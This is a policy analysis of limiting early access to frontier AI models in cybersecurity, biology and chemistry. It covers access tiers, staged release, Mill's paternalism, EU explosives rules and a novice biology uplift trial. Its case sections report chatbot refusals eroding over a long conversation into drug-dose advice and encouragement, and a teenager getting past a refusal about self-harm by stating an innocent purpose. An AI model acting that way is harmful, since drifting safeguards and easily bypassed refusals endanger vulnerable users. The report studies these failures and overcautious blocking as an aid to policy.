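# Restricting early access to frontier language models in the most dangerous domains

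## The question, the people it concerns and the ways to limit access

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Their developers offer them through chat products and programming interfaces. These models may also be able to help someone break into a bank's computers or grow a virus. Developers therefore treat some fields, chiefly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as dangerous domains, where a model's help could cause serious harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. All twelve policies provide for some limit, at release, on who may use a model's dangerous capabilities or on what the model will answer.

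Early access is use of a model before it is generally available. A proposal to restrict early access "in the most dangerous domains" can mean two different policies.

The first way to limit access is a defenders-first release. The developer gives the new model to people who already work to protect others in the dangerous domain, such as security engineers or public health laboratories. Everyone else waits, even those who want the model for something unrelated. The second way is a domain block. Everyone gets the model on the first day, but a safeguard stops it from answering in the dangerous domain, except perhaps for vetted users, whose identity and purpose the developer or a government has checked.

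A defenders-first release gives professionals in a dangerous domain access before other people, whereas a domain block restricts them more than most users unless it makes exceptions. On release day, a defenders-first policy may give a hospital microbiologist the whole model while a schoolteacher can't use it even for help with a worksheet. Under a domain block, the teacher has practically everything she could want, but the microbiologist keeps running into refusals.

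People confuse the two because the visible result is often the same. In either case, a stranger who asks for a working break-in tool may not get one. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "model access controls" can refer to limits on using a hosted model, on selling products built on it, or on publishing the model itself.

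A developer may well want both policies, one after the other or side by side. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, combines them in a sample scheme. Makers of major operating systems get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers get partial access, which lets them build a proof that a flaw is exploitable but doesn't give them a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a baseline model with safeguards in the dangerous areas. Anthropic has tried both policies with its Claude models. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to software defenders first, and it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dangerous domains blocked.

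### Uplift, dual use and the tools of restriction

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other resources available, usually the internet. Developers choose different baselines for this comparison. In the policies that METR excerpts, OpenAI measures its biological and chemical threshold against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. On either measure, a new model can show large uplift even if last year's free model gives the same answers. A fixed baseline stops risk from building up through a series of models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the one before. But for deciding who should get a new model first, the more useful comparison seems to be with what people can already use, because withholding an answer that is freely available elsewhere protects hardly anyone.

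A novice is ordinarily someone without training in the domain. OpenAI's threshold uses the word more broadly, for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's equivalent gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. Evidence about complete beginners isn't enough to establish how much a model helps people with this background.

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which a program attacks a system to find its weak points. The owner can use the results to repair the system, and an intruder can use them to break in. Their requests to a model look the same, so a safeguard that judges only the text will refuse some owners and help some intruders.

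The usual safeguard of this kind is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and flags those in a blocked category. When it blocks a harmless request, that is a false positive. Classifiers work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and with an open-weight model it need not. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish closed models, which people reach only through a controlled interface, from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training.)

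### Whom a restriction protects, and who pays for it

A restriction may protect the user, since an amateur who follows chemical instructions in his kitchen may be the only person hurt. It may also protect bystanders, such as his family or the ambulance crew, and the wider public if the harm spreads as a pathogen does or if somebody aims it at a crowd. Finally, it may protect those responsible for systems that could be attacked, such as hospitals, water utilities and the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

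These groups need different kinds of protection. The owner of a vulnerable system needs time above all. Once he has repaired a flaw, knowing about it is of little use to an attacker, so the restriction can end. *Asymmetry by Design* expects access to widen as defenders fix existing vulnerabilities. In biology, delay can also give people time to develop vaccines or improve checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but those take much longer, and a block may have to stay for years. Protecting users from themselves is harder to justify, because an adult who knowingly risks injuring himself has some claim to be left alone, though not if he also endangers his neighbours.

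The sources disagree on whether a good purpose should justify an exception. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic wants the model to refuse content that gives real uplift to people seeking mass casualties, even if the person asking is probably doing vaccine research, because it considers the risk of helping a malicious actor by mistake too high. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends finer distinctions. Developers should refuse one category of content to practically everyone and remove it from the training data, but open another to verified scientists under institutional oversight, with tighter limits on high-consequence agents even for them. The two positions are closer than they look, because Anthropic's example involves a guess about a stranger, while *BioTIER*'s exception requires verification and oversight.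 Checking a person's identity and having an accountable employer makes misuse less likely, though it doesn't rule out a malicious insider or a stolen password.

Restrictions first hurt researchers outside the approved group. Refusing harmless questions hinders legitimate science, as *BioTIER* notes, and a scheme limited to the most trusted companies shuts out skilled independent researchers who have no institution behind them. Restrictions also hurt small organisations. Water utilities, schools and clinics are already attractive targets with little money for security, and they are unlikely to pass a test of "maturity", meaning the ability to use a powerful tool safely. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore suggests giving priority to software suppliers and security providers whose work protects many such clients at once. That seems sensible, but it leaves those clients dependent on their suppliers'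 diligence.

Other countries also lose out, because developers and governments mostly choose early users close to home. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). If attackers obtain an equal capability anyway, by stealing a model, building one or downloading one slightly behind the frontier, every excluded defender is worse off than without the restriction. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this an "offensive overhang".

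### Six ways to limit access

From strictest to loosest, a developer can choose among the following.

1. No release. The developer keeps the model for its own staff, or runs it on other people's behalf and hands over only the results.
2. Vetted users only. The developer checks each customer's identity and purpose and gives the model to those who pass. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, went first to a small group of such customers, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports.
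3. General release with domain blocks. Anyone may use the model, and classifiers or trained refusals stop it from answering in the dangerous domain.
4. Access tiers. Anyone may use the model with the blocks on, and users who pass a given check have some of the blocks lifted.
5. General release with monitoring. The model answers most questions, while the developer watches for signs of misuse and closes the accounts of offenders.
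6. Downloadable weights. Anyone may copy the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can neither see nor stop what they do.

The order holds for the public as a whole but can fail for a particular person. For example, a microbiologist on an approved list has more access under option 2 than under option 3. Even under "no release", somebody still uses the model. *Model access for third parties*, an online essay on how outsiders fall behind the laboratories, ranks non-release as the most serious source of the gap, ahead of late release and of safeguards that don't bind insiders. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* concludes that if a model is too dangerous for the public, someone should also ask whether it is too dangerous for the company's own staff.

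*Asymmetry by Design* describes one useful intermediate arrangement, in which a government or developer keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to attack willing clients' networks, so that the clients learn their weaknesses without having access to the model. This would suit a water utility better than direct access to the model, which it lacks the staff to use.

The last option is the only irreversible one, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. Under the others, a developer who has blocked too much can later lift the block, and one who has approved the wrong customer can cut off that customer's access.

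### Testers, defenders and customers

Three sorts of people get models early, and an announcement of "trusted partners" may cover any of them.

Safety testers use the model to find out what it can do. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to apply, by 10 January 2025, for access to its next frontier models. They were to design new evaluations or build controlled demonstrations of serious harm that existing models could not cause. Testers often need a version without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model can do. They also need time, but often get little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, the firm Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed test may miss a dangerous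 capability, and the developer then chooses its restrictions believing the model is safer than it is.

Defenders use the model to repair their own systems or software that many people depend on. A defenders-first release is meant to give them a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' access to an equal one. A head start of one week is of little use if the repairs take three months. Ordinary customers with early access have no protective task. They try out a product, and the developer learns what sells and what breaks.

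The developer has an interest in who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral third party decide, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report. More recently, *The Glasswing Standard*, an online proposal, called for laboratories and government to agree on a standard group with early access to new models. A fixed group would make the choice more predictable, but it would also give its members a lasting commercial advantage.

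### GPT-2 and the idea of release in stages

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model and said the company would publish only a much smaller version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

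In May 2019 OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. It considered, among other things, how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes the final release as a test case for later developers. Others had already released larger models by then.

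GPT-2 was released to the public in stages by model size. Everyone got the same small model, then the same bigger one, and in the end everyone could download the weights. Sharing the model with partners was closer to current practice, in which developers distinguish between users and between subjects. Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model between stages. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

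### Narrowing access as capability grows

In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain (2026) proposed a general rule for graded access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more consequential in its field of use. Their first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and records of use as capability rises. The third consists of frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, through controlled interfaces and without downloading them.

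A system's tier is the highest that any of four measures indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The letters stand for capability, autonomy, domain and a combined measure of declared use and demonstrated safety. A model offered as a school tutor therefore goes in a higher tier if its capability warrants it. Within the tier, the permitted breadth of access X runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and may not exceed a ceiling B. The ceiling falls as capability, autonomy or domain risk increases, and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain give no numerical values for B, so a regulator or standards body would have to set the cut-offs.

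Toh and Jain warn against two mistakes. One is to give unrestricted access to each more capable model, which at the frontier means publishing weights and losing the power to monitor, revoke, patch or withdraw. The other is to let alarm about the most powerful models lead to tight restrictions on weak ones that could do little damage. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) makes the related point that overly restrictive access could centralise power or stifle critical research. Toh and Jain accept that their third tier concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad second tier and structured access for outside researchers will limit this concentration. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish regardless.

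The scheme is weak because it sorts whole systems. A general-purpose model that is dangerous in virology and harmless in every other subject is placed in a tier based on virology, so the schoolteacher loses access along with everyone else. Good safeguards widen access only within the tier. *Asymmetry by Design* argues instead that, at least for cybersecurity, safeguards can lower a model's effective capability enough to make it suitable for the public. Which view is right depends on how well domain blocks withstand determined attempts to get round them.

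## Amateurs who endanger themselves

People who ask a chatbot dangerous questions often have no plan to hurt anyone, and they are the ones who end up in hospital if the answer is bad. An amateur, meaning a novice acting alone for a private purpose, will not be on any list of vetted users, and a domain block may leave him without an answer about the chemical on his kitchen table. The refusal may protect him if he stops there, but some people go ahead without an answer.

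The documented cases differ most in what the user wanted. People who had accidents wanted to stay safe, and a better answer might have saved them. People intent on self-harm are in more danger from an accurate answer than from a vague one. Attackers want to hurt others, whether or not they expect to survive. Developers designed their domain blocks to stop attackers, and it is far from clear that these blocks help the other two groups.

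### Accidents

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. He had read that table salt is bad for the health and, having studied nutrition in college, decided to experiment with giving up chloride. Bromide builds up in the body and impairs the nerves. After three months, he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and in hospital he hallucinated and tried to escape. He recovered over three weeks.

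The man said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors suspect that the answer concerned some other use, such as cleaning, but they never saw the conversation. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT themselves, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about the purpose. The chatbot's role is therefore plausible but unproven, because the only evidence is the patient's recollection and the doctors' re-enactment. Other recent patients got bromism from dietary supplements bought online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

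The restrictions this report examines would not have helped the man who asked about salt substitutes. His question didn't look like chemical weapons work, and a classifier that flagged it would also have to flag many ordinary questions about cooking. The model also wasn't new, so limits on early access would not have applied. A better model might well have replied with a question about what the substitute was for, which would have been enough to help him.

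Sam Nelson was 18 when he asked ChatGPT in November 2023 how much kratom, a herbal drug, he could take without overdosing. ChatGPT refused to answer and referred him to a health professional. He replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), which draws on chat logs his mother supplied, reports that over the next 18 months the refusals gave way to recommended doses, plans for further binges and a good deal of cheerful encouragement. Nelson died on 31 May 2025, aged 19, from a combination of alcohol, kratom and the sedative Xanax.

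That night he had asked whether Xanax would relieve the nausea from kratom. The reply warned that the combination was dangerous, named a dose, and told him to take Xanax only if he had had no other depressants, such as alcohol. He had been drinking. A toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never recommend any amount of Xanax to someone on kratom, and that chatbots fail to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice depends on.

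Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT told him the combination was safe, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, and that it suggested Xanax unprompted, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The published log is hard to reconcile with both claims, since Nelson raised Xanax himself and the reply contained a warning. This hardly clears OpenAI, because a conditional warning that comes with a dose is of little use to a young man who has already taken one depressant and been coached by the same source for months. OpenAI responds that the version he used is no longer available; it retired the model, GPT-4o, in February 2026. The parents also want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, which gives personal health advice from users' medical records, according to CNA's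 *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

Nelson took drugs despite the model's refusals in 2023, and the answers it gave him in 2025 did not prevent his death. Its safeguards were also inconsistent. Two weeks before he died, a friend used his account to describe an enormous overdose, and the model at first rightly urged emergency care. Over the next ten hours its replies drifted back to tips, and it left out the dangers when Nelson asked it to. OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's safety training can degrade over a long conversation. Nelson needed a model that stayed firm throughout the conversation, and neither a waiting list for new models nor a block on weapons chemistry provides that.

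Similar cases are pending. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. As with the Nelson suit, these are one side's claims.

### Self-harm

SFGATE reports that seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, four of them about suicides. Others followed, including a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death, which Law360 covers in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In one complaint that SFGATE describes, a 17-year-old first got a refusal, then got an answer after giving an innocent reason for asking.

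If that account is right, a stated purpose that nobody checks offers very little protection. Checking credentials wouldn't help here either, because a suicidal doctor or chemist would pass any test of identity and profession. Someone in a crisis needs time and a person to talk to, so the sensible safeguard responds to signs of distress in any subject and from any user, including those with special access.

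### Two attacks in which only the attacker died

On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information on explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that ChatGPT had provided information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

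Both statements can be true, because a chatbot may help someone and still give no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. The police account doesn't establish whether one would have, and the police weren't certain what had set off the explosion.

Livelsberger is a poor example of an amateur killed by his own bomb, because he died of a gunshot and, as a career soldier, was no ordinary novice with weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that the sheriff thought he had probably planned to do more damage, and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. If so, his choice of vehicle was largely what kept bystanders safe.

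The bombing in Palm Springs, California, came closer to a massacre. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic there and detonated it, killing himself and destroying the building. The blast injured four other people and scattered debris across 250 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In January Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Three days later Daniel Park, who shared his views, came to stay for two weeks, and the two ran "experiments" in a garage. Prosecutors accused Park of shipping Bartkus large quantities of an explosive precursor, a chemical used to make explosives. Park died before his trial.

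The chatbot may have helped Bartkus very little, since he had an accomplice in the house, a large stock of chemicals and four months to prepare. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much it helped. But his case shows that a death toll of one proves little about the danger to third parties. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that officials likened one explosive recipe in the case to the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

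### Mill on bridges and poisons

The classic argument against letting a developer or government stop adults from endangering themselves is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In chapter 5, Mill applies two maxims: people don't answer to society for actions that concern only themselves, and they do answer for actions that harm the interests of others.

One of Mill's examples is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly.

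Poisons are a harder case, because the buyer may mean to use them on somebody else. Mill says a ban would be right if murder were their only use, but they also have innocent and useful purposes, so a ban hurts honest buyers. He accepts labels, because nobody can wish not to know that a thing is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, which would make the poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He proposes a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gives. If there is no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. These rules would take an honest buyer a few minutes and make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection.

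The modern equivalent of a label is a warning in the model's answer, and the equivalent of a register is an account with a checked identity, a stated purpose and a stored log. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, investigators read the attackers' chat records only after the attacks. A register works by making detection likely, so it would discourage a poisoner who hopes to inherit. It probably would not stop an attacker like Bartkus unless someone read the log in time, because a man who intends to die in his own attack has little reason to fear detection.

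Mill also writes that "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do", so if people may experiment on themselves, others may tell them how. He is less sure about advisers who make a living by promoting what society considers an evil. He leaves open whether the law may punish them, but he thinks a liquor dealer's interest in drunkenness justifies restrictions and guarantees. An AI company sells advice on everything and has no special stake in overdoses. But it does have a stake in long conversations, and the Nelson side's lawyers say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise them. To the extent they are right, OpenAI looks more like Mill's liquor dealer than like a friend giving an opinion.

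### Soft and hard paternalism

Later philosophers clarified what Mill's bridge example allows by distinguishing soft from hard paternalism. Paternalism is interference with a person for his own good. Soft paternalism, as Arneson (1998) defines it in *Paternalism*, permits this only if he did not choose the risky act in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalism permits it even if he knows what he is doing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Joel Feinberg, whose conclusion Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, allows the state to intervene temporarily for the same purpose.

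The bromide patient is close to a pure case for soft paternalism. He didn't know he was eating a poison, and a single question or a plain label would have fully respected his freedom. Nelson knew that drugs were risky, but he was anxious and depressed, was often intoxicated when he asked, and had come to trust the source of the reassurance, so it is unclear how voluntary his choices were. Mill's exception for people who can't reflect properly probably covers some of the nights he asked. It doesn't cover the whole 18 months, and stretching it that far would be hard paternalism.

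In *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that Mill's appeal to good consequences supports only a presumption against interference, and that even an appeal to the value of free choice permits some interference. He also distinguishes pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it is meant to protect, from impure paternalism, which restricts others as well. A domain block is highly impure, because to keep an amateur from burning himself it also blocks chemistry teachers, safety inspectors and parents who want to know what their child has swallowed.

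A common reply to Mill is that hardly any of these risks are private. A fire in a flat spreads to the flat above, fumes drift down the stairs, and rescuers are exposed to whatever the amateur has left there. This seems plainly right for fire, fumes and explosives. The Palm Springs bomb damaged surrounding buildings, and the police had to deal with chemicals in the garage where the two men had experimented. The reply seems wrong for the bromide patient, even though he took up a hospital bed for three weeks. If that were enough to make a risk public, it would also justify banning motorcycles and most mountaineering. So the reply gives a good reason to restrict help with things that burn, explode or release gas, but a weak reason to restrict help with what somebody eats.

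Mill warned that the aim of preventing harm to others could be used to justify too many restrictions, since almost any legitimate freedom can be said to make some offence easier to commit. A developer who blocked every question whose answer could conceivably endanger a third party would block much of chemistry, medicine and home repair.

### The European rule on explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is an attempt to distinguish amateurs from professionals in law, for chemicals. It defines a member of the general public as anyone acting for purposes unconnected with a trade, business or profession, and a professional user as someone with a demonstrable need for the chemical in connection with one. Professional users may acquire, possess or use the listed substances above set concentrations, but members of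 the general public may not.

The public can still buy the chemicals at concentrations below the limits. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), the legislators looked for a concentration at which a chemical keeps its legitimate uses but becomes significantly less likely to end up in a bomb. A member state may also license private buyers for some substances up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority considers the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether something weaker would do. A licence lasts three years at most. The fee may not exceed the cost of processing, and an applicant who is refused can appeal.

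Sellers do much of the screening. They ask a business customer for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use of the chemical, judge whether these are consistent, and keep the record for 18 months. They must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. Grounds for suspicion include a buyer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants unusual quantities, or insists on paying with large amounts of cash.

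These rules take Mill's poison register and add a ban on private purchase, which he would have disliked, and a duty to report at once, which corrects the register's weakness against attackers who don't expect to live to stand trial. The Council of the European Union (2019) judged that an earlier regulation, from 2013, had helped to reduce the threat but that controls needed strengthening. That is the legislators' opinion of their own work and is not backed by any count of prevented attacks.

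The regulation requires applicants to show need, but not skill. A farmer qualifies even if his field is small, and a clumsy professional gets the same chemical as a careful one, so the rule does little to prevent accidents among the people it approves. It also gives refused applicants published criteria, a capped fee and an appeal, which few chatbot users get when a classifier blocks them.

The analogy fails on quantity, because a shop can see that a customer wants a hundred times what a gardener needs, whereas an explanation is the same size whoever asks for it, and the recipient can copy it for free. Controls on materials, however, work wherever the buyer got his instructions, even from a downloaded model that no developer supervises. Park bought his chemical online in several transactions between October 2022 and May 2025, OPB reports. Under a rule like Europe's, a private buyer of a restricted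 chemical would have needed a licence or a convincing lie about his business for each purchase, and each seller would have had a chance to report him.

### When safety advice also helps an attacker

People who make something dangerous at home risk hurting themselves first. That risk, together with incompetence, is an unintended safeguard against would-be attackers. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that the more than 40 known plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s caused no mass casualties, chiefly because the perpetrators' preparations were crude. Even a trained doctor in Hyderabad, whom police arrested in November 2025, had allegedly failed to isolate the poison. He had used search engines and a chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers.

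Good safety advice weakens this accidental protection because it prevents injuries that would have ended an attacker's project, as well as injuries to hobbyists. A developer will want the model to give this advice if they consider only the hobbyists, and to refuse if they consider only the attackers.

Some safety advice helps amateurs without bringing anyone closer to a weapon, such as telling someone in trouble to stop, open a window, leave the room and call the poison centre, or explaining why a project is too dangerous to try at home. The conflict between protecting amateurs and preventing weapons arises with advice that lets the project continue, such as how to get through a hazardous step unhurt. A domain block that covers both kinds withholds the harmless advice with no gain in security.

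Nobody has measured the rates that would show how bad the trade is for the rest. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum post, proposed giving untrained people a budget, some equipment and a model, and setting them a harmless task such as growing glowing bacteria. Its author admitted that a university would probably never allow it, given the danger of letting a roomful of beginners experiment freely. Researchers have run laboratory trials with novices, but these measure success under supervision, not injuries in a garage.

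The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to make something dangerous without a model's help. If 20% injure themselves, 5% succeed, and a tenth of the successes hurt other people, there are 200 self-injuries and 5 incidents that hurt others. Suppose that with good help, 5% injure themselves, 15% succeed, and the same share of successes hurt others. There are then 50 self-injuries and 15 incidents. Help prevents 150 self-injuries but leads to 10 more incidents, so under these assumptions restriction does more good than harm only if one incident is more than 15 times as bad as one self-injury.

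In general, write S for the number of self-injuries and I for the number of incidents, with the subscript 0 for a world without help and 1 for a world with it. Let H be the number of self-injuries that one incident outweighs. As long as help increases incidents, restriction pays if

H > (S₀ − S₁) / (I₁ − I₀)

The threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. If good help also leads twice as many people to try, there will be 100 self-injuries and 30 incidents, and the threshold drops from 15 to 4. If attempts quadruple, self-injuries return to 200 and restriction is worthwhile however little weight an incident is given.

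Growth on that scale is hard to support with data. *How Far Will AI Go?*, by CivAI, a group that demonstrates AI's dangers, puts the number of people able to carry out some dangerous activity at 30,000 with the AI of 2022, 200,000 in 2026 and 1.5 million in 2028. It assumes that one in 100,000 of them would do it. These figures are also illustrations, and it is doubtful that the share would stay constant, since people who could acquire the skill only with a chatbot's help may be less determined than those who learned it without one.

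Wrong advice also changes the result. Suppose one amateur in five gets an answer with a mistake he can't see. Of those who follow such an answer, 40% are injured and none succeed. Everyone else does as well as before.

| Invented case | Self-injuries | Incidents that hurt others | Restriction pays if one incident outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, 1,000 attempts | 200 | 5 | (baseline) |
| Good help, 1,000 attempts | 50 | 15 | more than 15 self-injuries |
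| Good help, 2,000 attempts | 100 | 30 | more than 4 self-injuries |
| One answer in five wrong, 1,000 attempts | 120 | 12 | more than about 11 self-injuries |
| One answer in five wrong, 2,000 attempts | 240 | 24 | nothing: help is worse on both counts |

The last row is the worst case, in which the model sounds confident enough to attract beginners and is wrong often enough to hurt them. It also most resembles Nelson's experience. Concern for the amateur's own safety is therefore a reason to restrict help that is unreliable or that draws people in, but a reason to give him good help if he would try anyway.

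A register also changes the calculation. Suppose that a tenth of the 1,000 makers are attackers, that they cause all the incidents, and that a check on identity and purpose leads half of them to go without the model, without hindering anyone else. There would then be about 58 self-injuries and 10 incidents. Blocking everyone would be better than this only if an incident were more than 28 times as bad as a self-injury. Bartkus and Livelsberger illustrate why it is generous to assume that half the attackers would go without the model.

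The calculation so far gives every incident the same weight, which is its least realistic assumption. In the case of good help and 1,000 attempts, if an ordinary incident is as bad as 5 self-injuries, the 10 extra incidents do as much harm as 50 self-injuries. The help prevents 150, so restriction does more harm than good. But if one incident in a thousand is a catastrophe as bad as 20,000 self-injuries, the average incident is as bad as about 25. The 10 extra incidents then do as much harm as 250 self-injuries, and restriction does more good than harm. Yet the help adds only about a 1% chance of a catastrophe per thousand attempts, so someone who watched a few thousand attempts would most likely not see a catastrophe.

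The record of failed plots can't rule out a small chance of mass casualties. Even if as many as 7 in 100 ricin plots ended in mass casualties, a run of 40 without one would still occur about one time in twenty. When someone asks about mixing recreational drugs, the worst outcome is usually their own death, so the expected harm from a catastrophe is practically zero and the outcome depends on how good the answer is. For a question about growing a pathogen, that expected harm can outweigh all the other expected effects combined, even if nearly everyone who asks would only have hurt themselves.

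## Laboratory trials of novices helped by language models

The danger of a language model answering a question about growing a pathogen depends on how much the answer helps the person grow one. If beginners with a chatbot fail as often as beginners with a search engine, blocking beginners protects nobody. If trained biologists gain more than beginners do, a policy that blocks the public but exempts people with biology credentials gives the model to those it could help most. Researchers have tested beginners in the laboratory and on written problems, with very different results.

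### The Active Site trial

The largest bench experiment comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were close to the people with a basic technical background described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

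All the novices had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do for a novice and did not test how well safeguards work.

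The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants also had a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

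Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but mostly by small margins.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
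| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only the gap in cell culture comes close to statistical significance. If models made no difference, luck would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider, 80% against 63%, and was significant. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people more with starting tasks than with finishing them.

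### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so a little luck could have reversed the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the other group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

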